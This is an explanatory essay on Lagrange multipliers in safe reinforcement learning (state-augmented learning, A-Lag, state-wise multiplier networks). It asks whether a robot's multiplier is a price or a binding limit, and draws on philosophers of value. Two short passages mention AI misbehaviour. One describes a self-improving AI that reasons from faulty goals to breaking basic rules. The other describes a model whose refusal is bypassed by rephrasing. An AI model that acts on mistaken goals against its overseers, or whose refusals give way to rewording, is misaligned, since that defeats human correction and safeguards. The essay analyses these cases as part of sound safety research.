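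A language model may be more likely than a robot to learn a general rule. Before Safe RLHF begins, the model has learned from a vast amount of text in which people discuss how much risk a benefit is worth. Reinforcement learning could strengthen a way of weighing harm against help that the model already has, much as Turner now thinks it could strengthen existing thoughts about reward. It could also teach the model to refuse certain kinds of request without weighing anything. Either could keep the average cost under the limit, and we couldn't tell from the value of λ in the training log which one the model had learned.

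## Agents that keep a multiplier while they act

A few systems keep updating a multiplier, λ, after training and use it to choose actions. In these systems λ is part of the running agent, so it is more than a setting of the training program.

### A policy that takes λ as an input

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues designed state-augmented learning for tasks like the monitoring problem, in which no fixed λ leads to the right policy. Their policy network receives the current λ along with a description of the agent's situation. During training, the program samples many combinations of situation and λ, without searching for λ*, and trains the network to maximize the weighted reward at whatever λ it receives, whether 0.5 or 5.

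Dual ascent begins only when the agent starts acting. The multiplier λ starts at zero, and the program updates it after each fixed-length block of steps for as long as the agent runs. The network's parameters do not change.

Suppose the robot with three routes works this way, with a limit of 1, a step size of 0.4 and an update after every trip.

| Trip | λ before | Route | Cost | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
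| 1 | 0 | Fast | 10 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 3.6 | Safe | 0 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 3.2 | Safe | 0 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 2.8 | Middle | 2 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 3.2 | Safe | 0 | 2.8 |

From then on, the robot alternates between the middle and safe routes. Its average cost approaches 1 and its average return approaches 7, the best possible. The alternation works here because λ never stops changing. It was a problem during ordinary training because the designer eventually had to stop and deploy a single policy.

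Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They assume that some policy meets every constraint with room to spare, no single step can miss a requirement by more than B, and the average over each block of steps is an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run average. They also assume that the network has learned the best policy for each λ. Under these assumptions, the agent's long-run average meets the constraints with probability one, and its expected average return is at least P(d) − ηB²/2, where η is the step size.

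In the example, B is 9 because a trip on the fast route is 9 over the limit. The theorem therefore allows a loss of up to 16.2, which is more than the best return of 7. The robot does much better than this guarantee. With a step size of 0.04, the theorem would allow a loss of only 1.62.

The guarantee covers the agent's long-run behavior, not the policy it follows at any given moment. If an engineer froze λ at 2.8, the robot would take the middle route forever and incur twice the permitted cost. The theorem doesn't limit the cost of a single trip either, and the robot's first trip incurs ten times the permitted cost.

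In a larger test, an agent moved around a square and had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also considered running an ordinary training algorithm permanently. On the monitoring problem, that algorithm took roughly 8,000 more rounds to switch policies after λ passed the point where a different policy became best. A state-augmented network switches immediately because it has already learned both policies.

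### The multiplier as a memory

While λ stays above zero, it adds up past errors, as in ordinary training, so Calvo-Fullana and colleagues interpret it as a memory. Their constraints are minimums, so λ records the agent's total shortfall. The robot's limit is a maximum, so its λ is 0.4 times its total excess over the limit. After the first trip the total excess is 9 units, so λ is 3.6. After each later trip the total is 7 or 8 units.

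The robot never makes up this overspend, because it has to stay about 7.5 units over to keep λ near 3. It still complies in the long run, since 7.5 units spread over thousands of trips is almost nothing per trip. If the step size were 0.04, the robot would have to be about 75 units over before λ reached 3. A designer who reduces the step size to get a better guarantee on return therefore lets the robot expose people to more danger before λ restrains it.

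Because of the floor at zero, λ can accumulate past violations but not unused allowance. If the limit were 12, the robot would take the fast route every time and stay 2 units under the limit on each trip, but λ would remain at zero, so the robot could not carry the unused units over to later trips. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe the floor as limiting the credit an agent gets for doing more than a constraint requires.

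λ records past costs, but it also ends up close to the shadow price, λ*, because the robot keeps exceeding its cost limit until λ rises to that level. Suppose the pedestrian zone widens, which lowers λ* from 3 to 1.5, and the robot's training also covered the wider zone. With a step size of 0.04, the robot would take the safe route for about 38 trips in a row while λ fell to about 1.5. On each trip it trades reward for cost at the current λ, like a fixed-price agent. Over hundreds of trips it returns to the same average cost, as a fixed-limit agent would.

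### A-Lag

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* introduces A-Lag, a method that adds a multiplier to a trained network. The network controls an agent that makes several attempts at an unfamiliar task. The network takes a record of the earlier attempts as input and adapts the agent's behaviour while its own parameters stay fixed. It learned to do this by imitating a teacher program that searched for a hidden goal or speed limit and then used what it had found.

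The network outputs a probability and a predicted immediate cost for each action. A-Lag multiplies each probability by exp(−λ × predicted cost), then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

For example, an agent might choose between a risky action with probability 0.8 and predicted cost 1, and a careful action with probability 0.2 and predicted cost 0. When λ is 0, these probabilities stay the same. The probability of the risky action falls to about 0.60 when λ is 1 and to about 0.17 when λ is 3.

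λ starts at zero and changes after each attempt, which the paper calls an episode. The change is proportional to the difference between the episode's cost and the budget. In one running task, for instance, an episode that costs 8 with a budget of 5 raises λ by 2. λ also has a ceiling, which the researchers set by trying fixed multipliers on the training tasks and finding how large λ could be before the agent lost more than a quarter of its return. When the agent moves to a new task, λ goes back to zero.

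The paper shows that the adjusted probabilities minimize the sum of λ times the expected predicted cost and a measure of how far they depart from the original probabilities. This λ therefore sets how far the agent will depart from its trained behaviour to avoid a unit of predicted cost. It is not a rate of exchange between reward and cost, because reward does not appear in the formula and matters only through the original probabilities.

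The researchers tested A-Lag in five simulated environments. In DarkRoom, an agent searches a grid for a hidden goal among hidden obstacles. In PointGoal and CarGoal, robots navigate without sensing goals or hazards until they reach them. In HalfCheetah and Ant, robots run under a hidden speed limit. The researchers compared A-Lag with Safe AD, which uses the same kind of network without the cost prediction or the multiplier. They also ran A-Lag's own network with λ fixed at zero.

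| Environment | Cost, Safe AD | Cost, A-Lag with λ = 0 | Cost, A-Lag | Final return, Safe AD | Final return, A-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 3.85 | 3.64 | 3.45 | 0.894 | 0.832 |
| PointGoal | 10.04 | 10.20 | 9.69 | 0.173 | 0.164 |
| CarGoal | 14.77 | 14.28 | 11.80 | 0.489 | 0.461 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.70 | 3.89 | 3.59 | 206.7 | 218.5 |
| Ant | 5.55 | 3.54 | 4.08 | 350.9 | 286.4 |

A-Lag had a lower mean cost than Safe AD in all five environments and a lower mean final return in four. The multiplier did not cause all of these differences. In Ant, A-Lag's network already had a much lower cost than Safe AD when λ was zero, probably because two training runs of similar networks can turn out differently. The multiplier then raised the cost. It reduced the share of episodes over budget from 21% to 18%, but the episodes that did go over exceeded the budget by about 12 units on average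 instead of about 7.

The advantage over Safe AD also depended on the training data. When the researchers varied how much of the data came from a highly skilled teacher, A-Lag had the lower mean cost in 16 of 25 comparisons. The comparison with λ fixed at zero is better evidence that a running λ can change what an agent does, because nothing else about the agent differs. The multiplier reduced mean cost in four environments and the share of episodes over budget in all five, although the reduction in PointGoal was tiny.

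The paper also proves that raising λ never raises the expected predicted cost of the next action. This expected cost falls at a rate equal to the variance of predicted cost across the agent's possible actions. In the example with two actions, the expected predicted cost is 0.8 when λ is zero, and it initially falls by 0.16 per unit of λ. If every action has the same predicted cost, the variance is zero and λ has no effect.

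This result holds only while the record of past attempts stays the same. Once the agent acts differently, it reaches different situations, and the total cost of the episode may go up, as it did in Ant. The network also predicts only immediate cost. When a robot is heading for a distant hazard, the network may predict no cost for either braking or accelerating, and then even a very large λ gives the robot no reason to brake. The paper therefore doesn't claim that A-Lag will keep an agent within its budget.

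### A multiplier for every situation

State-augmented learning and A-Lag use a single λ for the whole task, but a designer may want a separate limit for every situation a robot can be in. Each limit needs its own multiplier, and a robot that moves continuously can be in infinitely many situations. In *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) therefore trained a neural network to produce the multipliers, assuming that similar situations have similar multipliers.

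Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, developed a more stable way to train such a network. For each situation, they estimate how many violations will follow if the robot continues with its current policy, giving later ones less weight. They multiply this estimate by a penalty factor, add the result to the situation's current multiplier, and train the network to output the sum. A situation's multiplier therefore keeps growing as long as the robot still violates the constraint after being in that situation.

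A large multiplier can mean that satisfying the constraint sacrifices a lot of reward, or that satisfying it is impossible. Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, use multipliers of this kind for highway driving. In their interpretation, zero means the situation is safe, a finite positive value means it is on the boundary of safety, and an infinite value means the car cannot meet the constraint. If a car is already too close to another to stop, no policy can prevent the violation, so its multiplier rises with every update. In practice, Fischer and colleagues treat any value above a set threshold as infinite.

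When the multiplier is infinite, the car cannot avoid the collision however much reward it gives up, so the multiplier does not show that the car would give up any amount to avoid it. On an empty road, a multiplier of zero means only that the constraint isn't holding the car back, and a collision there could still be harmful.

Zhang and colleagues mapped the multipliers for a robot that had to reach a target without touching obstacles. As the robot's speed increased, the multipliers rose around the obstacles because the robot needed more distance to brake. They fell inside the obstacles because a fast robot would leave sooner. In another task, a robot followed a circular path between boundaries. When it was moving east, the multipliers were highest towards the eastern side, especially where its turn would carry it closer to the boundary. An older method produced high multipliers almost everywhere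 at high speed. Their network still distinguished safe areas from dangerous ones, although its training data included very few examples of extreme speeds.

The robot doesn't use these maps to act, though they look like judgements about danger. Its policy network receives only the situation, and the multiplier network affects the policy only through training. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the multiplier network after training for risk assessment and safety monitoring. An operator could, for instance, stop the robot whenever the multiplier became too high. The multiplier would then influence what happened, but through the operator's decision.

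The car in Fischer and colleagues' system doesn't use its multipliers while driving either. At each moment, the trained policy proposes a path, which a conventional planner uses as a starting point for finding a better one. Training with these multipliers doesn't guarantee a safe policy. In simulated light traffic, the policy crashed or left the road in 31% of episodes when it drove alone, compared with 22% with the planner.

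### Policies that take the limit as an input

A designer can also give the policy the limit instead of a multiplier. Bohez and colleagues proposed this for walking robots that should use as little energy as possible while reaching a minimum speed. They train one policy for a range of minimum speeds and give it the chosen minimum as an input. Training also uses a multiplier that depends on this minimum, but the part of the system that produces the multiplier is separate from the part that picks actions.

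Suppose the robot with three routes has learned in this way to handle any limit up to 2. It takes the middle route on half of its trips when the limit is 1 and on three quarters when the limit is 1.5. An observer could calculate a slope of 3 from its returns at these limits. The robot does not need to store this slope, only which mix of routes to use at each limit.

Safe AD and A-Lag both take the remaining budget as an input, which carries much the same information as the multiplier in state-augmented learning. For example, suppose the robot in the earlier table has a total budget of 100 for 100 trips. After 40 trips it has spent 48, so it has 52 left for the other 60. It is 8 units over its average limit, so λ is 3.2. Anyone who knows the number of trips and the step size can work out λ from the remaining budget, or the remaining budget from λ.

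Training teaches a network to use λ and the remaining budget differently. A network that receives λ learns to maximize return minus λ times cost, so the robot keeps alternating between two routes and incurs a total cost of 108 over its 100 trips. A network that had learned to make the best use of its remaining budget would keep the total cost to 100. But a network may not learn this well. Safe AD received the remaining budget at every step and still exceeded its budget in 12% to 36% of episodes, depending on the environment.

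### Whether a running multiplier is a valuation

State-augmented learning is the strongest case for treating λ as a valuation, because the robot's choice of route depends on the value of λ when it chooses. If an engineer changed λ from 3.2 to zero between trips, the robot would take the fast route instead of the safe one on the next trip. The robot resembles Marshall's consumer, who also acts on a rate that rises after she overspends.

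However, λ rises because the robot has spent more time among pedestrians, not because that time has come to matter more. Between the robot's first and second trips, λ goes from zero to 3.6 while the danger to pedestrians and the robot's knowledge of it stay the same. After two trips on the safe route, λ has fallen to 2.8, although another trip through the zone would be as dangerous as before.

The robot starts with λ at zero and gives cost no weight until its cost has exceeded the limit. Its first trip counts as a lapse only because the program that updates λ compares the cost with that limit. A driver who nearly hits a cyclist may also be more careful for weeks and then gradually relax, and we don't conclude that she never cared about cyclists. Her case differs from the robot's because the near miss probably frightened someone who already cared, or taught her that the road was more dangerous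 than she had thought.

The reply is more convincing for money than for danger. A consumer who has overspent has less left for everything else, so each remaining pound is worth more to her. But the danger of another second in the pedestrian zone does not usually depend on how many seconds the robot has already spent there. A running λ could therefore be a reasonable valuation of the remaining allowance, but it is a poor valuation of the harm the allowance limits.

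A-Lag's reset of λ between tasks is weaker evidence against a valuation than it first appears. An engineer could save λ and load it for the next task. The reset also erases the record of past attempts, so the agent forgets where the hazards were as well as how far it exceeded the cost limit. The network's parameters survive the reset, and they were learned by imitating a teacher that avoided places where it had already incurred a cost. If the agent has any lasting concern about cost, it is more likely to be in those parameters than in λ.

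Whether λ belongs to the agent also depends on what counts as the agent. If the agent is only the policy network, λ is an instruction from outside, and the network is like a buyer who reliably pays whatever rate her employer sets that day, though the rate isn't her own. If the agent also includes the program that updates λ, then both λ and the limit are internal states. Setting λ to zero would affect the robot with three routes for only three trips before it went back to alternating between the middle and safe routes. If the limit were raised from 1 to 2, the robot would take the safe route at most once more, then take the middle route on every trip for as long as the new limit stayed in place.

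## What it takes for an agent to hold a valuation

Knowing that a robot chooses its routes using a running λ doesn't settle whether it values anything at that rate, partly because economists and philosophers have used "valuing" in several senses. These range from senses that a thermostat could satisfy to ones that perhaps most animals could not.

The fixed-limit agent is a good test case for these meanings. Under a limit of 1, the robot with three routes splits its trips evenly between the safe and middle routes. Its return is 7, and λ* is 3.

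### Rates that fit the choices

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a way to study demand without guessing what consumers think. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the basket she bought. On the strictest reading of this idea, a valuation is nothing more than whatever trade-off rate fits an agent's choices.

To infer a rate of 3 from the robot's choices, though, an observer has to know what the robot turned down. Compared with always taking the safe route, it accepted one more unit of cost for 3 more units of return, so its rate is at most 3 units of return per unit of cost. Always taking the middle route would have returned 10 at a cost of 2. If the robot could have done that and declined, its rate is at least 3. But if the limit ruled out that policy, the robot did not decline it, and its choices fit any rate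 from 3 down to zero, the rate of a robot that does not mind cost at all.

Different combinations of preferences and beliefs can produce the same choice. In the philosopher Daniel Hausman's example, Romeo kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead, not because he prefers death to a life with her. Similarly, a robot that deducts 1.5 per unit of cost but estimates every cost at twice its true value ranks routes the same way as one that deducts 3 and estimates costs correctly.

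In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved more generally that any policy fits many combinations of a goal and a way of pursuing it. A robot that keeps out of the walking zone may be pursuing safety competently, pursuing danger but always picking the worst means, or following a routine with no goal. They also showed that choosing the simplest combination does not identify the real goal, because the absurd combinations are about as simple as the sensible one.

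An economist can reply that we usually know roughly what an agent believes and what it could have done. Suppose we do, and that the robot could have chosen policies over the limit. Its choices across many buildings then show that it ranks every policy within the limit above every policy over it, and ranks policies within the limit by return. This ranking is consistent, but it sets no rate at which extra return makes up for exceeding the limit, since no amount of return makes a policy over the limit rank above one within it.

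The ranking also violates the independence axiom, a rule decision theorists usually impose on choices between gambles. The axiom implies that a coin toss between two options never ranks above both of them. The robot ranks always taking the middle route below always taking the safe one, because the middle route breaks the limit. But it ranks a coin toss between the two above either, because the toss earns 7 and complies. No assignment of values to single trips produces this ranking. An observer who requires valuations to obey the axiom will therefore conclude that the robot has none, while one who accepts any consistent ranking will conclude that it has a preference but no fixed rate for trading reward against what the limit restricts.

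### The pattern that predicts an agent

Many philosophers require more of a valuation than that it fit the agent's past choices. Svavarsdóttir (2020) describes valuing as an attitude that grounds dispositions to act and feel that are stable across time and circumstances, along with dispositions in deliberation and attention. If we leave feelings aside for now, a fixed-limit agent has a stable disposition never to plan for a cost above 1. But it has no stable disposition to trade reward against cost at a rate of 3, because when the pedestrian zone widens, λ* drops to 1.5 while the agent still keeps to the limit of 1.

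Daniel Dennett defended an influential account of this type. We take what he called the intentional stance towards a system when we assume that it has the beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation, and predict that it will act on them sensibly. Dennett held that if this strategy predicts the system's behaviour reliably and in detail, the system really does have beliefs and desires, whether or not anyone can find them written down inside it. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he compared them to patterns in data, which are real if they allow a description of the data that is shorter than a list of every item.

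An observer who assumes the robot has a limit of 1 can predict how often it takes each route, and can keep using the same limit when the routes change. If the observer instead attributes a multiplier to the robot, its value has to change whenever the routes do, and even the correct value would not predict those proportions. Similarly, a commuter who always catches the 8.15 walks at a different speed from each house she lives in, and although we can calculate each speed, the train she catches is what stays the same when she moves.

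Dennett recognised that very simple systems fit too many interpretations. A thermostat that keeps a room warm would do the same job in a water tank, so its behaviour gives little reason to say that it wants a warm room in particular. The same problem arises for the robot that faces the same three routes on every trip. Saying that it keeps its average cost to 1 predicts no more than saying that it tosses a coin. The description in terms of the limit becomes better only when the routes change and the robot changes how often it takes each one in response.

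Researchers have since tried to make the idea precise for artificial agents. Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg used Bayes' rule in 2018 to compare two explanations of a system's behaviour.

A system can be described as a device that maps inputs to outputs or as an agent that picks actions to reach some goal, and the description to adopt is the one that better predicts its behaviour. *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (Goldstein and Lederman, 2025) takes this interpretationist approach to language models. A language model's behaviour is varied enough that coin-tossing is no longer a serious rival explanation. But its behaviour can also change with the wording of a question, and a trade-off rate that appears under one wording and disappears under another is a weak pattern.

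One objection is that accounts like Dennett's ignore how an agent produces its behaviour. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up a stored reply to everything anyone could say. A robot might similarly have memorised the right mix of routes for a thousand buildings. A defender can answer that the robot will fail in a building it hasn't memorised, so testing predictions about new buildings will reveal the memorisation. This answer works for any list small enough to be physically stored, but it implies that the robot's behaviour in familiar buildings cannot establish that it holds a limit, let alone a valuation.

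### Valuing as more than preferring

According to Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, a person who values something believes that it is valuable, and also tends to feel various emotions about it, to experience those emotions as merited, and to treat certain facts about it as reasons for action. He told Marshall, in *Death Afterlife Justice and Value*, that this rules out theories on which valuing is just a kind of desiring or believing.

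A warehouse manager who valued the pedestrians' safety in this sense would be alarmed by a near miss and would think her alarm justified. She would see a group of schoolchildren near the walking zone as a reason to slow the robots down, whatever the limit allowed. The fixed-limit robot has at most a narrow part of these dispositions. If another firm's robots started racing through the zone, it would do nothing differently, because its cost function counts only its own seconds there. Scheffler also thinks that valuing a thing is almost conceptually connected to wanting to preserve it. But if the manager raises the robot's limit from 1 to 2, the robot takes the middle route on every trip from then on.

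Scheffler does not reduce what people value to a sum either. He asks his audience to imagine knowing that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after their own deaths. He expects them to react with dismay, without first adding up all the joy and suffering that would end to decide whether the news was bad. An economist might still compute a rate from how much these people would pay to divert the asteroid, but that rate would be a poor description of their dismay.

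Emotions may not be necessary for valuing. Someone whose feelings are dulled by illness may still keep her promises and visit her father, and it would be harsh to say that she no longer values either. Scheffler says only that valuing "normally involves" these elements, which allows for cases like hers. It less clearly allows for an agent that never had any of the emotions.

Elizabeth Anderson's account focuses on how to treat a thing. *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends* (Chang, 2001) quotes passages in which she says that to value something is to adopt a favourable attitude towards it that can survive rational reflection. Different things call for different attitudes. Love for a mother, for example, differs from love for a friend in kind, not in amount. So the concept of intrinsic value generally gives a thing "a status, not a weight", and deliberation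 is about what one owes it.

A multiplier is a weight by construction. On Anderson's view, a robot designer who gave pedestrians' safety a weight of 3 would be mistaken to put their safety into a sum at all, so changing the weight to 30 would not correct the mistake. A limit looks more like a status, because it can't be traded for reward. But Anderson also says that principles about status generally apply to each person instead of aggregating across people, and the robot's limit applies to an average. It permits several minutes of danger to whoever is in the zone on a bad shift if other shifts are quiet. A designer who wanted to give each pedestrian their due would need a different type of constraint.

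Chang thinks Anderson goes too far in concluding from the distinction that one cannot compare a friendship with a sum of money. Chang replies that comparing things requires no common unit and does not commit anyone to maximizing anything. A friendship is plainly better than some bubble gum, though no unit measures both. An agent could therefore treat a person's safety as having a special status and still judge that it matters more than parcels.

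### Friends and money

Joseph Raz went further in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), arguing that refusing certain comparisons is part of having certain goods at all. Philosophers call such goods constitutively incommensurable. "Incommensurable" sometimes means only that two goods have no common unit, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* mostly reserves it for goods that nobody can rank. The entry also notes that Raz uses the word interchangeably with "incomparable".

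Chang illustrates the idea with a billionaire who offers her a million dollars to end her friendship with Eve. According to Raz, most people would refuse such an offer and be indignant at the suggestion that they might accept. Social conventions make these responses part of friendship, much as they do listening to a friend who is depressed. Someone who lacked these responses could have companions of a sort but would not be capable of friendship.

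Raz knew that people give up friends' company for money in other ways. Many take a better-paid job in a distant city, and nobody is indignant at the idea. He attributed the difference to what each exchange symbolises. Companionship and work are both parts of a life, and people can legitimately choose their own balance between them, but taking cash for not seeing someone expresses a lack of respect for that person. Similarly, people who would refuse a lump sum to breathe in a carcinogen may accept a higher wage for a job that exposes them to it.

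Raz then considers what someone must believe for her refusal to express a high regard for friendship. She cannot think that friendship is worth less than money, or exactly as much. If she thought it was worth more, she should be glad to buy a friend at a good price, and people are not. Raz concludes that she must think the two incomparable. This holds only for people who take part in friendship. In his view, those who say that money matters more to them are incapable of having friends, though they are not mistaken.

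Chang finds it hard to believe that friendship depends on believing that friendship and money are incomparable. If she judges that her friendship with Eve is worth more than a dollar, she can surely still be Eve's friend. Nor could someone considering the question for the first time lose all her friends by answering it wrongly. Incomparability is also symmetric, so it is difficult to see how believing that friendship and money are incomparable could express a higher regard for one than for the other.

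Chang also doubts that people are as unwilling to make these trades as Raz supposes. Nobody can simply buy a friendship, because friendship needs a history of genuine concern. But if God offered to rewrite the past so that a lonely rich man had a friend, in return for his yacht, she thinks the man would and should accept. She would also give up her toaster oven to save a life. Reluctance to sell a friendship is consistent with ranking friendship above money, and Chang points out that Raz himself mentions a ranking that would explain reluctance either to buy or to sell friendship, in which someone most wants to avoid exchanging friendship for money at all, and after that prefers friendship to money.

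Chang proposes that some goods are "emphatically better" than others, rather than incomparable with them. Her friendship with Eve is emphatically better than a million dollars if it is better than that sum and would still be better than any larger one. The claim doesn't extend to every friendship. Chang thinks her friendship with her butcher, with whom she exchanges slightly forced pleasantries, is worth something but is not better than a million dollars' worth of goods.

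Chang's definition suits the fixed-limit agent well. The agent ranks complying with a return of 7 above breaking the limit with a return of 10, and it would still do so if breaking the limit returned 10,000. She describes emphatic betterness as a local priority in which a threshold level of one good beats anything below the threshold, and a limit is such a threshold. Incomparability would be a worse description, because an agent that could not compare compliance with return would have no reason to choose compliance every time.

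The robot's problem still contains nothing like the distinction Raz considered most important, between giving up a friend for money and moving to another city. A second in the walking zone counts the same whether the robot is there for a bonus or because a delivery route goes through it.

### A parent who keeps Sundays free

An observer can compute a rate from the robot's conduct, but the robot may not hold that rate. Whether an agent holds such a rate is easier to judge with a person. Suppose a freelance translator with two young children never works on Sundays. She would give up an ordinary day off for £150. If nobody offers more than that for a Sunday, her rule makes no difference to her income. Above £150, the rule binds. When one client offers £400, the rule's shadow price is £250, and when another offers £1,000, it is £850. She turns both down, as she would any other offer for a Sunday.

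So the inference is not valid in general. The shadow price was £250 one week and £850 another, but she would never have sold a Sunday for either amount on top of the £150. The amount she gives up by keeping the rule depends on what clients offer, and she did not change her mind when they raised their offers.

Someone who identifies valuations with revealed preferences can say only that her price is above £850. She may have no price at all, since refusals set only a lower limit. If she allowed herself one working Sunday a month, an observer could also use an acceptance, but even that might not reveal her price. If she worked one Sunday for £400 and declined a second at the same fee, her price would seem to be exactly £250. But perhaps she settled on one Sunday because her children don't mind one, and she would decline a second even at £4,000. If she took the best-paid offer each month, that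 would show only how she uses the Sunday she allows herself, like the robot choosing among jobs within its limit.

An interpretationist would look at more of her life. Suppose she spends one Sunday helping a neighbour out of a flooded flat for nothing, and works another for £300 because her son needs dental surgery. A single price for Sundays predicts neither choice, since she has refused £1,000. An economist could keep the price by adding a large value for helping neighbours and another for her son's teeth, but would have to add more values for each new case. A simpler explanation is that she gives her Sundays to people who need her and doesn't sell them.

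Another parent might turn down £400 and £600 to give up a Sunday, accept £900, and do the same every month whatever she needed the money for. An interpretationist would credit her with a price between £600 and £900, even if she insisted that her Sundays were sacred. We can infer from her conduct that she holds a rate because she refuses offers below it and accepts offers above it, whereas a shadow price exists whenever there is a limit and something to gain from loosening it.

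On Scheffler's account, someone can value a thing and still sell it, or refuse to sell it without valuing it. The parent who sells a Sunday for £900 may miss her children all day and think that she is right to miss them. The parent who never sells may be keeping a habit that no longer means anything to her, or avoiding an argument with her mother.

On Raz's account, a rate that correctly predicts every choice can still fail to show how the agent values what they give up. A nurse whose contract includes some Sunday shifts and a father who accepts cash from his former wife to stay away from their children may give up the same number of Sundays for the same money, so the calculation gives both the same rate. Raz would say that the nurse has struck a balance between work and family, and that the father has shown he lacks something a parent should have.

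Economists routinely make this calculation for risks to life. If workers accept an extra £500 a year for jobs with an extra annual risk of death of one in 10,000, the implied value of preventing one death is £5 million. This figure can be useful for deciding how much to spend on road barriers, but it doesn't imply that any of the workers would agree to die for £5 million.

### Prices and bindings

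Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, raised the same issue about ethics in 2008. *Seq Rerun Prices or Bindings*, by MinibearRex, summarizes his question as whether ethical rules are just large penalties attached to certain actions or bindings that hold in every situation.

A binding is different from an infinite weight. A translator who put an infinite weight on losing a Sunday would never take a train on a Saturday evening, in case it broke down and kept her away until Monday. A translator with a binding declines Sunday work but can still take the train. Similarly, an infinite weight on cost would make the robot take the safe route on every trip, while a robot with a fixed limit uses its whole allowance. One could instead put the infinite weight on exceeding the limit, but the weight would then add nothing to the limit itself.

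Yudkowsky's example of a useful binding is the secrecy of the confessional. A priest who hears a murderer confess has a chance to talk him out of killing again. If priests broke that secrecy whenever enough lives were at stake, murderers would know this and would not confess. The priest gets his chance because he is someone who would keep the secret even when breaking it looked worthwhile.

This defence of bindings weighs benefits against harms. If that implies a rate for trading one against the other, the rate belongs to whoever decided to have the rule. A church may compare the good that secrecy does with the harm when it sets the rule for confession, and a priest hearing confession then follows the rule without making the comparison. In the same way, a designer may weigh danger against deliveries when she picks a limit, without the robot having any rate for trading one against the other.

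A second defence is that an agent may be wrong about the exception. *Ethical Injunctions* discusses things one should not do even if they seem right, such as in the case of an AI that is improving itself while people are still testing and adjusting its goals. Such an AI could reason correctly from faulty goals to something terrible. If it finds what looks like an excellent reason to break a basic rule, that reason may be more likely to come from an error in its goals or reasoning than to be sound.

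Suppose the robot in the three-route example wrongly believes that the fast route returns 35 instead of 18. A fixed-price agent that deducts 3 per unit of cost scores the fast route at 5 and the other two at 4, so it takes the fast route on every trip and incurs ten times the permitted cost. A fixed-limit agent with the same belief takes the fast route on one trip in ten and the safe route on the rest. Its average return drops from 7 to 5.4, but its average cost stays at 1. The limit would not help if the robot believed that the fast route cost 1 instead of 10, because it would then take that route on every trip under either rule.

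### What a trained network could hold

If a valuation is any exchange rate that fits an agent's choices, a trained network can easily have one, but so can a vending machine that reliably exchanges a chocolate bar for £1.20. Few people who worry about a robot's attitude to pedestrians mean something this minimal by "valuation", but this is the only account on which computing a rate that fits is enough to show that the agent holds one.

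On the dispositional and interpretationist accounts, whether an agent holds a valuation depends on what its network learned. The robot that accepts or declines jobs holds a valuation of about 3 per unit of cost if its frozen policy keeps accepting unfamiliar jobs worth more than that and declining the rest, even if λ* in its new surroundings is 1.5. A network that takes the limit as an input and uses it correctly in new buildings holds a limit in the same sense.

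Many trained networks may have adopted neither the price nor the limit, even though both appear in the training problem. Training may have produced a set of habits that happened to satisfy both. A network that learned only separate responses to familiar jobs would have no rate at which it made trade-offs, and nothing would keep it within the limit if the mix of jobs changed.

The richer accounts of valuing exclude more cases. On Scheffler's account, a robot that has no emotions and cannot grasp one thing as a reason for another does not value a second of safety at 3 or at any other rate, and its refusal to trade is not a commitment to the pedestrians. Anderson's account gives the same result, because the robot has no attitude of respect or concern that reflection could endorse. For Raz, a refusal matters because of the judgement it expresses, and the robot's compliance expresses none. The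 limit may instead express the robot's designer's respect for the pedestrians.

It is harder to say whether language models hold valuations. They have learned from human writing what friends owe each other and which offers are insulting. A model can decline a bribe in indignant terms and give reasons that a thoughtful person would accept. This resembles the part of valuing that Scheffler describes as treating considerations as reasons. Whether language models have emotions, or anything close enough to count, is disputed. The indignant wording is weak evidence that they do, because a model would learn it from human writing whether or not it had emotions. Training can also produce a model that refuses a request containing certain words but complies when the user rephrases it. Even an interpretationist would not attribute a valuation to the model on the basis of such a refusal.

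The worry about the warehouse robot remains however these questions are settled, because a robot without emotions that holds a price in the dispositional sense will still drive among the pedestrians when parcels become valuable enough. The dispositional sense of valuation is therefore the relevant one here, and in that sense the robot's price or limit consists in what it would do with offers it has not yet had.

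## Telling a price from a limit by behaviour

A tester can't tell whether a robot holds a price or a limit by watching it in the building where it trained. The policy that solves the constrained problem also maximizes return minus λ* times cost, so an agent with a fixed price of λ* can behave exactly like an agent with a fixed limit. The tester has to change something that would lead the two agents to choose differently.

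### Widening the zone

Suppose the robot with three routes has trained under a limit of 1. It takes the middle route on half of its trips and the safe route on the rest, and λ* is 3. The manager then widens the pedestrian zone, which raises the middle route's constraint cost from 2 to 4 and changes nothing else.

A fixed-limit agent can now take the middle route on only a quarter of its trips, which keeps its average cost at 1 and gives it an average return of 5.5. A fixed-price agent that deducts 3 per unit of cost scores the middle route at 10 − 12 = −2 and the safe route at 4, so it takes the safe route every time. A frozen policy that learned only to alternate between the two routes keeps alternating, and its average cost doubles to 2.

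Next, the manager announces that the limit is now 3. The fixed-limit agent raises its share of trips on the middle route to three quarters. The fixed-price agent doesn't change its behaviour, because its price never depended on the limit. The frozen policy doesn't change either, because it has no input for the limit.

| Agent | Original zone | Widened zone | Widened zone, limit announced as 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
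| Fixed limit | Middle route on 1/2 of trips: cost 1, return 7 | 1/4 of trips: cost 1, return 5.5 | 3/4 of trips: cost 3, return 8.5 |
| Fixed price of 3 | 1/2 of trips: cost 1, return 7 | Never: cost 0, return 4 | Never: cost 0, return 4 |
| Frozen policy | 1/2 of trips: cost 1, return 7 | 1/2 of trips: cost 2, return 7 | 1/2 of trips: cost 2, return 7 |

At a price of 3, the fixed-price agent is indifferent between the safe and middle routes, so its entry for the original zone shows only one possible result. The manager should avoid announcing a limit of 2, because the fixed-limit agent would then match the frozen policy by taking the middle route on half of its trips.

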